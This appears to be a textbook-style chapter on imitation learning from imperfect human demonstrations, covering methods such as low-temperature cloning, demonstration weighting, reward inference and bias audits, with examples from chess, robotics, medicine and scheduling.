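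If 60% of people make the same mistake and 40% choose correctly, the first clone is wrong 60% of the time, while the second is wrong every time because it always takes the most common action.

Engineers can move gradually from the first clone to the second by lowering a number called the temperature, $\tau$:

$$\pi_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

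A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In this example, a temperature of 0.5 raises 0.6 to 0.82, and a temperature of 0.25 raises it to 0.98. At temperatures near zero, the policy almost always takes the most common action.

An imitator that picks the most common action can be right even when most demonstrators are wrong, as long as the right action is more common than any single wrong one. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a large set of fictional facts and simulated writers who each knew some of them and had random false beliefs about the rest. They trained a language model on text from 100 of these writers, each right about only 20% of the facts. At temperature zero, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. At temperature 1, models trained this way were about as accurate as the writers.

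Real errors usually lie somewhere between scattered and shared. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of $n$ is worth when the correlation between any two members is $\gamma$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand people count as about ten.

One person's repeated attempts are likely to share that person's habits. *AI-Guided Molecular Simulations in VR* (2024) describes an experiment by Madirolas and colleagues in which people traced shapes on a touchscreen. Combining different people's paths gave an error 2 to 5 times lower than that of the individual paths, but combining one person's repeated attempts did not bring the same improvement. Ten demonstrations from ten people may therefore cancel errors better than ten from one person, provided the ten people do the task in roughly the same way.

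### Clones that beat the chess players they copied

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this idea in *Transcendence*, their term for a model outperforming everyone who produced its training data. They first proved that plain copying can't achieve this for a single decision. At temperature 1, an ideal clone reproduces the average of the people's probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best person's. Lowering the temperature removes this limit.

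They then trained three networks, each with 50 million parameters, on games from Lichess, a chess website. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300 and the third from those rated up to 1500. The networks received the moves as text, without the rules or a picture of the board. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels.

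At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not outperform the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes such mistakes. Consistent with this, they found that moves in common positions varied less among the higher-rated groups. Players rated 1500 may be limited largely by knowledge they all lack, which a majority vote among them cannot supply.

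Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, from 37.8% to 39.95%, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that a weak player often plays reasonably until one blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

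An earlier chess program, Maia, did something similar. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes how its developers trained nine versions to predict human moves, each on 12 million games from a different rating range between 1100 and 1900. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the version trained on players rated about 1100 later had a Lichess rating of 1487 in blitz, a fast form of chess.

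A vote among weak players is still far from good chess. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a network on 1.07 billion games between players rated 1800 or higher. The network won 163 of 200 games against the 1500 model from the transcendence study, drew 30 and lost 7. The better players don't fully explain this result, because the new network was also about four times larger and represented moves better. But a low temperature did not make up for the difference between the two models.

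Taking the most common move can also discard good ones. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained on pooled games suppress rare but effective moves. They trained a separate network on the games of each of ten grandmasters, combined the five strongest, and used another small network to choose which of them to rely on in each position. The combination played better against Stockfish than any individual network or a model trained on the pooled games.

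A further problem in sequential tasks is that some policies need randomness to make progress. In the drawer task described earlier, a policy without memory is always more likely to wait than to pull the handle, so at a temperature near zero the robot would wait forever.

### Filtering by outcome

The simplest way to remove mistakes is to delete the demonstrations that contain them. This requires judging which demonstrations were good, usually by whether they succeeded. Li and colleagues, for example, cloned a coding model using only the runs whose solutions passed the tests.

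Deleting failed runs does not remove every bad decision, because a run can succeed despite one. Suppose that 60% of drivers take a bend too fast and leave the road one time in ten, while the other 40% slow down and always stay on it. After the engineer deletes the crashes, 54 fast runs and 40 slow ones remain out of every 100. Fast runs still make up 57% of the data, so a clone that takes the most common action still drives too fast. The engineer could instead compare the success rates of the two actions, 90% and 100%. This comparison needs enough runs of each kind, and it is misleading if the road tended to be wetter for the fast drivers and the data does not record that.

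Filtering by outcome also removes hard cases. If half of the drives on icy roads fail but almost all drives on dry roads succeed, filtering removes half of the examples of driving on ice, where examples are most useful.

Even so, a good filter can be very effective. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, mixed expert and poor demonstrations of simulated robot tasks and used automatic rules to label each action as good or bad. They kept only unbroken stretches of good actions and varied the required length. On a block-sweeping task, going from the loosest filter to the strictest raised the share of the remaining data that came from experts from 22.7% to 84.3%, and the success rate of plain cloning from 53.3% to 94.7%, although the strictest filter also left the least data.

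### Weighting by skill

Weighting keeps all the data but makes some of it count for more. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, give a formula that covers filtering, weighting and their own method:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a)} \; \sum_{a' \in C(s,a)} w(s,a') \ln \pi_\theta(a' \mid s)$$

The first sum runs over the recorded pairs. $C(s,a)$ is the set of actions the person might have meant, and $w$ is the weight of each. In ordinary cloning, $C$ contains only the recorded action and $w$ is always 1. Filtering sets some weights to 0, and skill weighting uses values between 0 and 1.

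An engineer who knows how skilled each person is can use a standard formula to weight their votes. When people choose between two options and make independent errors, a weighted vote is most accurate if someone who is right with probability $p$ has the weight $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A person who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so one person at 90% outweighs five at 60%.

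A demonstrator's skill affects what a clone learns. As described earlier, policies for one task in the 2021 robomimic study by Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues did better when trained on data from one experienced operator than on data from a mixed group, though differences in style may explain part of that gap. For another task, placing a can in a bin, the study includes 300 demonstrations from six people, two in each of three groups labeled better, okay and worse. An engineer can compare skill levels more cleanly by training on each pair's data separately.

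Most datasets have no such labels, so engineers must estimate skill from the recordings. ILEED (Mark Beliaev and colleagues, 2022) treats demonstrations as good where the person acts consistently and as poor where their actions vary. It needs to know which person gave each demonstration. BCND (Fumihiro Sasaki and Ryota Yamashina, 2020) works without that information. It trains a clone, weights each recorded action by the probability the clone gives it, and trains again with those weights. In the first example, one round raises the probability of the right action from 60% to 82%, and the next raises it to 93%.

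BCND and ILEED both treat agreement or consistency as a sign of quality. If 60% of people make the same mistake and the other 40% choose correctly, BCND raises the probability of the mistake to 69% after one round and 77% after the next. ILEED can rate a person who always makes the same error above one who is usually right but less consistent.

### Looking for a simpler policy nearby

Sagheb and Losey's own method, Counter-BC, allows the policy to learn actions that nobody recorded. For each recorded action, $C$ contains every action within a chosen distance $\Delta$ of it. The weight $w$ on each action in $C$ is the probability the policy gives that action, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. The loss is lowest when the policy commits to a single action in $C$, whichever one it is.

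Suppose a driver steers by 4, 6, 4 and 6 degrees in four almost identical situations. A flexible network trained by ordinary cloning may learn to zigzag between these values. With a tolerance of $\Delta = 1$ degree, 5 degrees is acceptable in all four situations. Because neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, the network will probably learn a steady angle. If $\Delta$ is too large, the policy also smooths out steering differences that matter.

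Sagheb and Losey tested Counter-BC with 20 people, who drove a simulated car through an intersection, balanced a pole and drove around a racetrack. Trained on their data, Counter-BC scored 10% higher than ordinary cloning at the intersection, 39% higher with the pole and 2,370% higher on the racetrack. The racetrack difference is probably so large because the ordinary clone made hardly any progress. Trained on data from robomimic's six operators, Counter-BC had a success rate on the can task that was 21% higher than that of ordinary cloning and 11% higher than that of BCND.

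The same 20 people also used a joystick to teach a real robot arm to play air hockey. Each practiced for a few minutes and then recorded two minutes of play, which included missed and badly hit pucks. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained each method 50 times on random samples of 200 to 3,200 state-action pairs, equivalent to 10 to 160 seconds of play. Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than ordinary cloning, BCND or a simplified version of ILEED. The comparison with ILEED is not quite fair, because the simplified version lacked labels showing who gave each demonstration.

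Counter-BC needs no scores or names, but the engineer must choose $\Delta$ by guessing how large people's errors are. The method also assumes that everyone was trying to do the same thing. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, it will probably learn only one way. Nothing in the method corrects an error that everyone shares. If every driver steers 2 degrees too far left, a policy that always does the same is already consistent and close to the data.

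### Ranking demonstrations

To correct a shared error, a method needs some information about which behavior is better. A ranking can supply it. In 2019, Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, which learns a reward function $R$ from pairs of demonstrations in which someone has judged one better than the other. It models the probability that demonstration $j$ is better than demonstration $i$ as

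$$P(i \prec j) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in j} R(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in i} R(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in j} R(s)}$$

and adjusts $R$ to make the actual judgments as likely as possible. If $j$ has a total reward of 5 and $i$ has 3, the probability is 0.88. A reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for a policy with a high reward, which may be higher than that of any demonstration. If the better drivers in the ranking brake a little earlier than the worse ones, the policy may learn to brake earlier than all of them.

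D-REX, a later version, generates its own rankings. It clones the demonstrator, adds more and more random actions to the clone, and assumes that the runs with more randomness are worse. This removes the need for human judgments, but the runs with the least randomness are ranked best even when they repeat a mistake the demonstrators share. Both versions also need an environment in which to train the policy by trial and error.

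An inferred reward can leave out things people care about. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) used T-REX, which infers a reward from demonstrations, to train a policy to balance a pole on a cart. The policy earned an almost perfect return of 199, compared with 116 for the demonstrations, but moved the cart far more than the demonstrators had. If the demonstrators also wanted the cart to stay still, they might not have accepted the policy.

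### Doing well enough by every measure

Shah and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, which holds that people facing a hard decision often settle for a result they find acceptable instead of looking for the best one. A beginner may be happy to land a spacecraft in a game without crashing, even if the landing is slow and jerky. Their method, MinSubFI, therefore looks for a policy that is at least as good as the demonstrations on every cost in a list, so that it needn't know how much each cost matters to the person. For each cost $k$, it calculates

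$$\big[\alpha_k\big(f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde{\xi})\big) + 1\big]_+$$

where $f_k(\xi)$ is the cost of the policy's run, $f_k(\tilde{\xi})$ is the cost of the demonstration, and $\alpha_k$ sets how large a lead is enough. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. The method adds up the results and trains the policy to make the sum as small as possible.

Suppose the costs are the car's average distance from the middle of the lane, with $\alpha = 0.1$ per centimeter, and the number of sharp corrections, with $\alpha = 0.5$. A driver averages 30 centimeters and makes 5 sharp corrections. A policy that averages 15 centimeters and makes 6 scores 0 on distance and 1.5 on corrections. To bring both scores to zero, it has to average at most 20 centimeters and make at most 3 corrections. A very poor demonstration soon stops influencing the policy, because the policy already beats it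 by enough to score zero on both costs.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on 100 landings by non-expert players of a lunar lander game. The table gives the average return.

| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Human players | 173 |
| Behavior cloning | −75 |
| GAIL | −254 |
| T-REX | −569 |
| T-REX, using the listed costs | −310 |
| MinSubFI, without practice | −25 |
| MinSubFI, with practice | 193 |
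| MinSubFI, comparing parts of runs (two versions) | 6 and −76 |
| MinSubFI, with costs it learned itself | −487 |

Only one of the five versions of MinSubFI beat the players' average, and it did so by 20 points, while the players' returns ranged from −419 to 303. The averages come from only three training runs per method. Shah and colleagues did not tune any of the methods extensively, so the very low scores of the others may partly reflect poor settings. The result shows that a policy can outperform the average of imperfect human players, but not that it will do so reliably.

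MinSubFI can correct a mistake that everyone makes if the mistake raises one of the listed costs. For example, if all the players land too hard, a policy that lands more gently still improves its score. But someone has to write the list, and training doesn't penalize harms that are not on it.

### Written critiques

A score shows that an action was bad but not what was wrong with it. Yang and colleagues add this detail by attaching a short written critique to each recorded action, describing how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good, and how the movement should change. They train a small language model to predict the critique from a state and an action. During training, they penalize the policy for choosing actions that make the expert's critique less likely than the expert's own action does.

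The experiments covered eight simulated tasks, with 50 runs for each of five trained policies. Adding the critiques to behavior cloning raised success from 54.8% to 80.4% at putting a lid on a box and from 34.4% to 47.2% at pushing two blocks to their targets. The critiques made almost no difference on a task that required inserting a peg precisely (67.2% against 66.4%). An older method that weights demonstrations by their resemblance to expert data reached 82.0% on the box task without any critiques, but it did very badly with the two blocks.

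Critiques helped most when the data was poor. On the block-sweeping task described above, critiques raised the success rate from 53.3% to 72.0% with the loosest filter. With the strictest filter, plain cloning succeeded 94.7% of the time, compared with 88.0% with critiques.

A program produced these critiques from measurements such as the distance between the gripper and an object, using rules the researchers wrote for each task. When Yang and colleagues used critiques from OpenAI's o4-mini model instead, success on the box task was 55.2%, about the same as with the program's critiques in random order. The model's advice on how to move matched the program's only 18.8% of the time. o4-mini was released in 2025, so newer models may do better. The method can correct a shared error if the critic can recognize it, but a critic that makes the same error would approve it. In the main tests, the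 method also needed demonstrations that someone had already identified as expert.

### Why behavior can't separate aims from mistakes

Each remedy depends on an assumption or on outside information, and there is a theoretical reason for this. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behavior alone can't reveal which of a person's actions are mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function, $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, $p$, which represents how the person turns aims into actions, including any errors. Together these give the policy:

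$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer can at best learn the policy $\pi$, and many different pairs of preferences and decision process produce the same policy. Suppose a driver always speeds up at a yellow light. The driver may care more about time than safety and be acting sensibly, or may care mostly about safety and misjudge the distance. More recordings won't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same action at every light.

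There are also extreme explanations that fit any behavior. One is that the person plans perfectly and wants to do exactly what they do. Another is that the person plans as badly as possible and wants the opposite. A third is that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. This problem is more fundamental than the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning described earlier, which arises even when researchers assume that the person acts well.

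Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation does not work either, because the extreme explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Once an observer has described the policy, adding that the person wants to follow it takes only a few more words. A realistic account of human values and errors contains much more information, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

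This doesn't contradict the results of Counter-BC, which also looks for a simple policy but adds the assumption that people's intended actions are close to their recorded ones. Its results depend largely on that assumption, which fails when people share a large error.

The replies to Armstrong and Mindermann mostly accept the proof and discuss which assumptions to add, as they both recommend. One approach is to specify the kinds of error people make. In a 2016 paper, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman modeled people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. If someone walks past a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian café and ends up in the doughnut shop, their model can treat this as a lapse. It can also explain a longer route as a way to avoid the temptation. But if the person makes a kind of error the model leaves out, the inferred preferences may be wrong.

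A second approach is to learn what errors people make in tasks where the aim is known, then assume they make similar errors elsewhere. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 with simulated people in small grid worlds, along with a version that starts by assuming people are close to optimal. Learning the errors gave better results than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network they used to imitate human planning was imprecise, and the resulting losses outweighed the method's gains. They concluded that systems still need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

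The third approach uses evidence other than the actions, such as rankings, corrections, or what people say they regret. It also requires assuming that this feedback reflects people's aims better than their actions did. That is often plausible, since a driver who watches a recording and says "I should have braked there" has more time to think than they had on the road. But the assumption can fail, because people may give the answer they think is expected, or defend a habit because everyone around them has it.

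For an engineer, the result mostly means that someone has to decide what counts as a mistake. Researchers could show clearly that clones beat the chess players they copied because the rules of chess determine what counts as a mistake. This is harder to judge in jobs where professionals disagree about good practice.

### Auditing for a shared bias

An audit has to include decisions that nobody questioned. People usually look for errors where demonstrators disagree, which misses the errors that demonstrators share. The procedure below combines the methods in this section with some ordinary checks.

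1. Write down what counts as a good result before examining the recordings, and have the people the policy will serve agree to it. This supplies the assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary.

2. Search for common actions with poor results. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, show how to do this in chess. They trained a network on 256 million positions to predict both the next human move and the result of the game. For each possible move, they calculated
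$$\Delta(s,a) = Q^{\pi_H}(s,a) - V^{\pi_H}(s),$$
where $V^{\pi_H}(s)$ is the expected result if a person of that skill plays on as usual, and $Q^{\pi_H}(s,a)$ is the expected result if they first make move $a$. A large positive value means that people usually miss a better move. In a test with 20 players and 600 games, suggesting such moves significantly improved the results of weak and average players.

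3. Draw a random sample of situations in which at least 80% of people did the same thing. The previous step can miss a mistake that everyone makes, because the record then has no results for the right action. Find the right action in another way, such as an exact calculation, a simulation, or the judgment of people with different training who haven't seen what the group did.

4. Measure each person's error with its direction, and average over people for each situation. Suppose ten drivers typically differ from the right position by 30 centimeters. If their errors are independent, the average of the ten should usually be within about 10 centimeters of the right position. An average of 25 centimeters to the right on most left-hand bends points to a shared habit. It also helps to correlate people's errors across situations. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*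 (2026) did this for 15 language models estimating quantities and found an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after reducing the influence of extreme items.

5. Check the reference answers. In the same study, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error only slightly. With human demonstrators, the engineer should also ask people to explain their choices, because they may have known something that isn't in the record.

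6. Change a detail that should not matter and repeat the decision. For example, show the drivers the same bend with a different car in the opposite lane. If their choices change and they agree that they shouldn't have, the group has made a mistake by its own standards.

7. Run the clone at a temperature of 1 and again near zero, in a simulator if necessary. If it does better near zero, many of the errors were scattered. If it does worse, the most common action is probably wrong at some important point, or the policy needs randomness, as it does at the drawer.

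8. Correct the actions that the audit found to be wrong, retrain the policy, and test it on situations the audit did not use. If the group's habit appears in the new tests as well, the corrections were probably too few, or the policy has learned them only for the situations in the sample.

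## Learning from the records of doctors and planners

The audit in the last section requires people to repeat their decisions and explain them, but often nobody is available to do so. Hospitals, transplant registries and dispatch offices hold records of huge numbers of decisions that people made for their work, not to train a policy. These records are inexpensive and cover real cases, but they lack much of what a staged demonstration provides.

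### What a working record leaves out

A treatment policy can't be tried out on patients during training. DAgger would let a half-trained policy direct a patient's care, and DART would deliberately add noise to the doctor's doses. Some researchers use a simulator instead. *Towards Superhuman Imitation Learning for Sequential Head-and-Neck Cancer Treatment Decisions* (Corna, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates complete courses of treatment and rewards the policy for beating physicians on outcomes such as relapse and long-term side effects. The policy's quality is limited by how accurately the simulator predicts the effects of treatment.

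A record also contains the outcome of only the option that was chosen. When a surgeon turns down a donated liver for a patient, the record shows how long the patient lived without it, but nobody knows how long they would have lived with it. Behavior cloning ignores even the recorded outcome. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) describes a hypothetical medical community whose doctors prescribe statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, based only on cholesterol levels. A policy cloned from these doctors would prescribe statins in the same way whether or not the drugs prevented heart attacks.

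Analysts can partly fill this gap by reweighting the record. Suppose doctors gave a drug to 20% of patients in a certain condition, and a new policy would give it to all of them. Each treated patient counts five times and each untreated patient isn't counted. This requires estimating how often doctors choose each treatment, which cloning can do. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) makes this estimate by finding the most similar patients in the record and checking what their doctors did. But the weights multiply with each decision. After five decisions like the one in the drug example, a patient whose treatment matched the new policy every time counts 3,125 times, so the answer may depend on a few patients. Reweighting also can't help if no doctor ever gave the drug.

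The reasons for a decision usually go unrecorded too. A doctor may hold back a drug because the patient looked worse than expected from the numbers, which makes the patient's appearance a hidden confounder.

Practice also changes over the years. If doctors gave a treatment to 20% of eligible patients before a new guideline and 80% after it, a policy cloned from equal amounts of data from both periods gives it to 50%, which matches neither. Splitting the data at random into training and test sets hides the problem, because both sets contain the same mixture. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones is safer. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* used this kind of split for models that copy clinicians' diagnoses and orders. In a randomized, blinded comparison, other clinicians judged the models' diagnoses much as they judged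 the original ones. This suggests that the diagnoses were plausible, but it doesn't rule out a bad habit that the judges share with the clinicians the models copied.

### Children on life support

In *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026) tried to copy clinicians' decisions through a whole course of treatment. ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation) uses a machine to support patients whose heart or lungs are failing. The data cover 78 children at a Dallas hospital, who were on average 4.66 years old and treated for 215 hours. The study excluded children with congenital heart disease because their care is more complex.

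For each hour, the policy receives 48 numbers. Of these, 46 are the averages of 23 measurements that physicians selected, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and the change in each since the hour before. The other two are the type of ECMO and whether the child is on the machine at that time.

The hospital's data don't show when clinicians intervened, so the researchers had to infer the actions. They treated a large enough change in a quantity from one hour to the next as a decision to raise or lower it. The thresholds were 25 mmHg for the oxygen pressure in arterial blood, 5 mmHg for the carbon dioxide pressure, 5% for oxygen saturation and 10% for the concentration of oxygen given to the child. These four quantities can each rise, fall or stay the same, which gives 81 combinations. That was too many to learn from 78 children, so the researchers trained two predictors for each quantity,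 one for whether it changes and one for the direction.

They compared an ordinary neural network, an ensemble of 200 decision trees, and TabPFN, a network that had already learned from many artificial tables of data and needs no further training for a new one. Each method learned from 77 children and predicted the care of the remaining child, and this was repeated for every child. TabPFN had the best balanced accuracy on all four quantities. Balanced accuracy gives each kind of action equal weight, so a model that always predicts "no change" scores only one-third. TabPFN's probabilities were also closer to the actual frequencies.

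However, clinicians set only one of the four quantities, the oxygen concentration. The other three are measurements of the child's blood, which also change when the child gets better or worse. The policy could partly predict even random fluctuations, because its input includes the current reading and an unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower one. Accurate predictions of these "actions" are therefore weak evidence that the policy has learned how clinicians decide.

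Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, had far more data, with 19,711 courses of sepsis treatment and 7,234 of diabetes treatment, and tried to separate good decisions from bad. They judged single steps instead of filtering whole courses by outcome, using a rule based on clinical knowledge to flag actions that had an immediate bad effect when a better option was evident. They trained one policy to copy the flagged actions, another to copy the rest, and a third to copy a mixture of the first two. They then inferred a reward from the ranking of these three policies and trained a final policy on that reward.

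The estimated death rate from sepsis was 19.6% lower than with the best competing method, and the estimated rate of high blood sugar in diabetes was 12.2% lower. The policy has not been used to treat anyone, so these estimates rely entirely on old records. The rule can also count a decline caused by the illness against a treatment.

### Measuring the distance from an ideal

A cloned policy predicts what a doctor will do but doesn't describe how the doctor's judgment differs from good practice. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) proposes a framework for describing the difference. To separate aims from mistakes, the investigator specifies what the doctor should aim for, such as a correct diagnosis with few tests, and the computer infers how the doctor falls short.

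The framework has a planner, $F$, which turns parameters into behavior, and an inverse planner, $G$, which searches for the parameters whose behavior best matches the recorded behavior, $\phi$. The closest imitation the model allows is then $F(G(\phi))$.

In the main example, the doctor can't observe the illness directly and forms a belief, $b$, from test results. Three numbers describe the doctor. Flexibility, $1/\alpha$, measures how strongly the doctor prefers the action that seems best to a default habit:

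$$\pi(a \mid b) \propto \tilde{\pi}(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(b,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{\pi}(a)$ is the default probability of action $a$, and $Q(b,a)$ is how good the action seems to the doctor. Suppose two actions are equally common by default and seem to be worth 10 and 8 points. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the doctor picks the better one 98% of the time, but with $\alpha = 10$ only 55% of the time.

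Optimism, $1/\beta$, measures how much the doctor favors assumptions that lead to good outcomes, such as that tests are more reliable than they are. A negative value means pessimism. Adaptivity, $1/\eta$, measures how willing the doctor is to change their beliefs in response to evidence.

Jarrett and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated clinic where half of the patients are ill and each test is right 70% of the time. Each test takes off 1 point, a correct diagnosis adds 10 and a wrong one takes off 36. After two positive tests in a row, the chance of illness is 84%, and diagnosing it earns 2.9 points on average. After three, the chance is 93% and the average is 6.6 points. A neutral doctor waits for the third test. An optimistic doctor, who overrates the evidence, stops after two. So does a doctor who weighs the evidence correctly but has low adaptivity.

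Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't tell these last two doctors apart. It assumes that both act perfectly, so it underestimates how much they mind wrong diagnoses. The true penalty for a wrong diagnosis is 3.6 times the reward for a correct one, but the method estimates 2.7 for the optimistic doctor and 2.6 for the other. The new method distinguished the two using 1,000 simulated runs. This matters because only the optimistic doctor would benefit from learning how unreliable the tests are.

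Jarrett and colleagues then used data on 1,737 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a study that collects information every six months. The decision was whether to order an MRI scan. They deducted 1 point for each scan and awarded 2.5 points once the doctor was more than 90% sure whether the patient was normal, mildly impaired or had dementia. The estimate of $\beta$ was 3.86 for all patients, 602 for those with the ApoE4 genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for people over 75. They conclude that doctors were less optimistic about these three groups, which fits medical knowledge about who is at risk.

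The figures look more dramatic than they are because optimism is $1/\beta$. It is 0.26 for all patients and below 0.002 for each of the three groups, so clinicians were practically neutral about all three, and the differences between them mean almost nothing. The estimates also depend on the point values the researchers chose. The patients were in a research study, so some scans may have followed its timetable instead of a doctor's judgment. The researchers present the parameters as a useful summary of behavior and don't claim that they explain how clinicians think.

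### Following beliefs as they change

In that example, one set of parameters has to describe the whole record. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, allow for a decision-maker whose beliefs change with experience. A contextual bandit is a series of separate choices in which each choice affects its own result but not the next situation. The researchers treat liver allocation this way. Whenever an organ becomes available, someone picks a patient from the waiting list. (The choice also takes that patient off the list, so the assumption is only approximately true.)

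Let $x_{t,i}$ be the list of features of patient $i$ at decision $t$, and let $\rho_t$ be the weights the decision-maker gives to those features. The probability of choosing patient $i$ is

$$P_t(i) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\,\rho_t \cdot x_{t,i})}{\sum_j \exp(\alpha\,\rho_t \cdot x_{t,j})},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ makes the choice less random. The weights vary around an average, $m_t$, which represents what the decision-maker currently believes about the importance of each feature.

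One version of the method assumes that the decision-maker updates these beliefs after each result by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. The data don't include how the decision-maker judged each result, so the algorithm alternates between guessing those judgments and re-estimating the beliefs. The other version assumes only that beliefs change gradually:

$$m_t - m_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

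This makes large jumps between neighboring decisions unlikely, so the estimate for one decision also draws on the decisions before and after it.

Hüyük and colleagues applied the second version to US data on patients who registered for a liver transplant between 1995 and 2020. They used eight features, including age, weight difference and blood measurements of creatinine, bilirubin and INR (a measure of clotting). In 2000, creatinine and INR were the least important features. Their importance rose during the 2000s, fell toward the end of the decade and rose again from 2015.

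These dates fit events that the algorithm had no information about. The MELD score, which rates the severity of liver disease and gives most weight to INR and creatinine, came into use in 2002. Patients with conditions such as liver cancer then increasingly received priority through exceptions to the score, until a 2015 rule capped these exceptions. Bilirubin is also part of the score but gained importance only from 2008, and the researchers suggest possible reasons for the delay but don't establish one. Much of the change they found probably reflects new rules more than what doctors learned from their own patients, but the method describes both as a change in beliefs.

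The researchers also ran simulations in which they knew the true beliefs. For a decision-maker who changed abruptly, as doctors might after a new guideline, the gradual version had an average error of 0.150, compared with 0.262 for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes no change. Cutting the record into five periods and fitting each separately gave an error of 0.333, and using ten periods gave 0.398. When beliefs changed steadily, the gradual version's advantage was smaller, at 0.134 against 0.165. An engineer who deals with changing practice by training only on recent years should therefore check that enough data remain.

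In *Inverse Online Learning*, Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022) studied how clinicians decide whether to accept a liver offered for a patient. Their model uses a running summary of earlier patients and outcomes to produce new weights for each decision. Given one accepted and one rejected offer, it assigned the accepted offer a higher probability of acceptance 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.3% for behavior cloning with a neural network. Allowing for change over time improved the predictions only a little, but it revealed plausible patterns. The MELD score dominated decisions when it was new and mattered less later. Clinicians who had rejected an offer were less likely to reject the next one if the patient had done badly than if the patient had done well.

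In their model, Chan and colleagues assume that the data contain everything the clinicians knew, and that the clinicians always chose what they thought best for the patient. They acknowledge that neither assumption can generally be checked, and warn that people could misuse such methods to unfairly attribute bad intentions to someone.

### Copying a planner

People who schedule crews, deliveries or appointments also have to decide before they know what will happen next. In this work, a program can often replace the person as demonstrator. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, from January 2026, classifies the options. Human planners know about local conditions that no mathematical model includes, but they can be inconsistent, and large datasets of their decisions are expensive. Programs differ in how they treat the future:

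- A myopic program considers only the immediate cost.
- A deterministic program plans for a single forecast.
- A full-information program plans with the actual future, which is possible only for past or simulated cases.
- A two-stage program samples several possible futures and makes the decision that works best on average, as if it will learn everything else immediately afterward.
- A multi-stage program allows for information that arrives bit by bit, and is usually too slow to use.

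A program can also solve its problem exactly, stop early with a good answer, or follow a rule of thumb.

The test problem was a simulated clinic with four physicians, each with 300 minutes and 20 appointments. About 100 patients called during each session, a quarter of them urgent, and the urgent ones tended to call late. After each call, a receptionist had to assign the patient to a physician or refuse the request. The penalty was 200 points for refusing an urgent patient and 50 for refusing a routine one. Assigning a patient to a physician they didn't ask for carried a tenth of the penalty for refusing them.

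The researchers trained a small network on about 400,000 decisions by each program and tested it on 1,000 new sessions.

| Who decides | Average cost | Urgent patients refused (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb (preferred physician if free) | 3,380.1 | 46.5 | – |
| Copy of the full-information program | 2,137.4 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Copy of the deterministic program | 1,961.9 | 11.4 | 1 |
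| Copy of the two-stage program, 5 futures | 1,758.3 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Copy of the two-stage program, 15 futures | 1,695.1 | 6.1 | 12.1 |
| Copy of the two-stage program, 30 futures | 1,678.5 | 6.0 | 23.7 |
| The two-stage program itself, 30 futures | 1,647.2 | 5.8 | – |
| The full-information program itself | 1,299.2 | 1.2 | – |

The full-information program makes the best decisions, but its copy is the worst of the five. Suppose one appointment is left when a routine patient calls, and there is a 40% chance that an urgent patient will call later. The full-information program refuses the routine patient only in the 40% of sessions where the urgent call comes. The copy's input doesn't include later calls, so it is the same in all these sessions. If the copy takes the most common action, it always accepts the routine patient and loses an average of 0.4 × 200 = 80 points, whereas always refusing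 would lose only 50.

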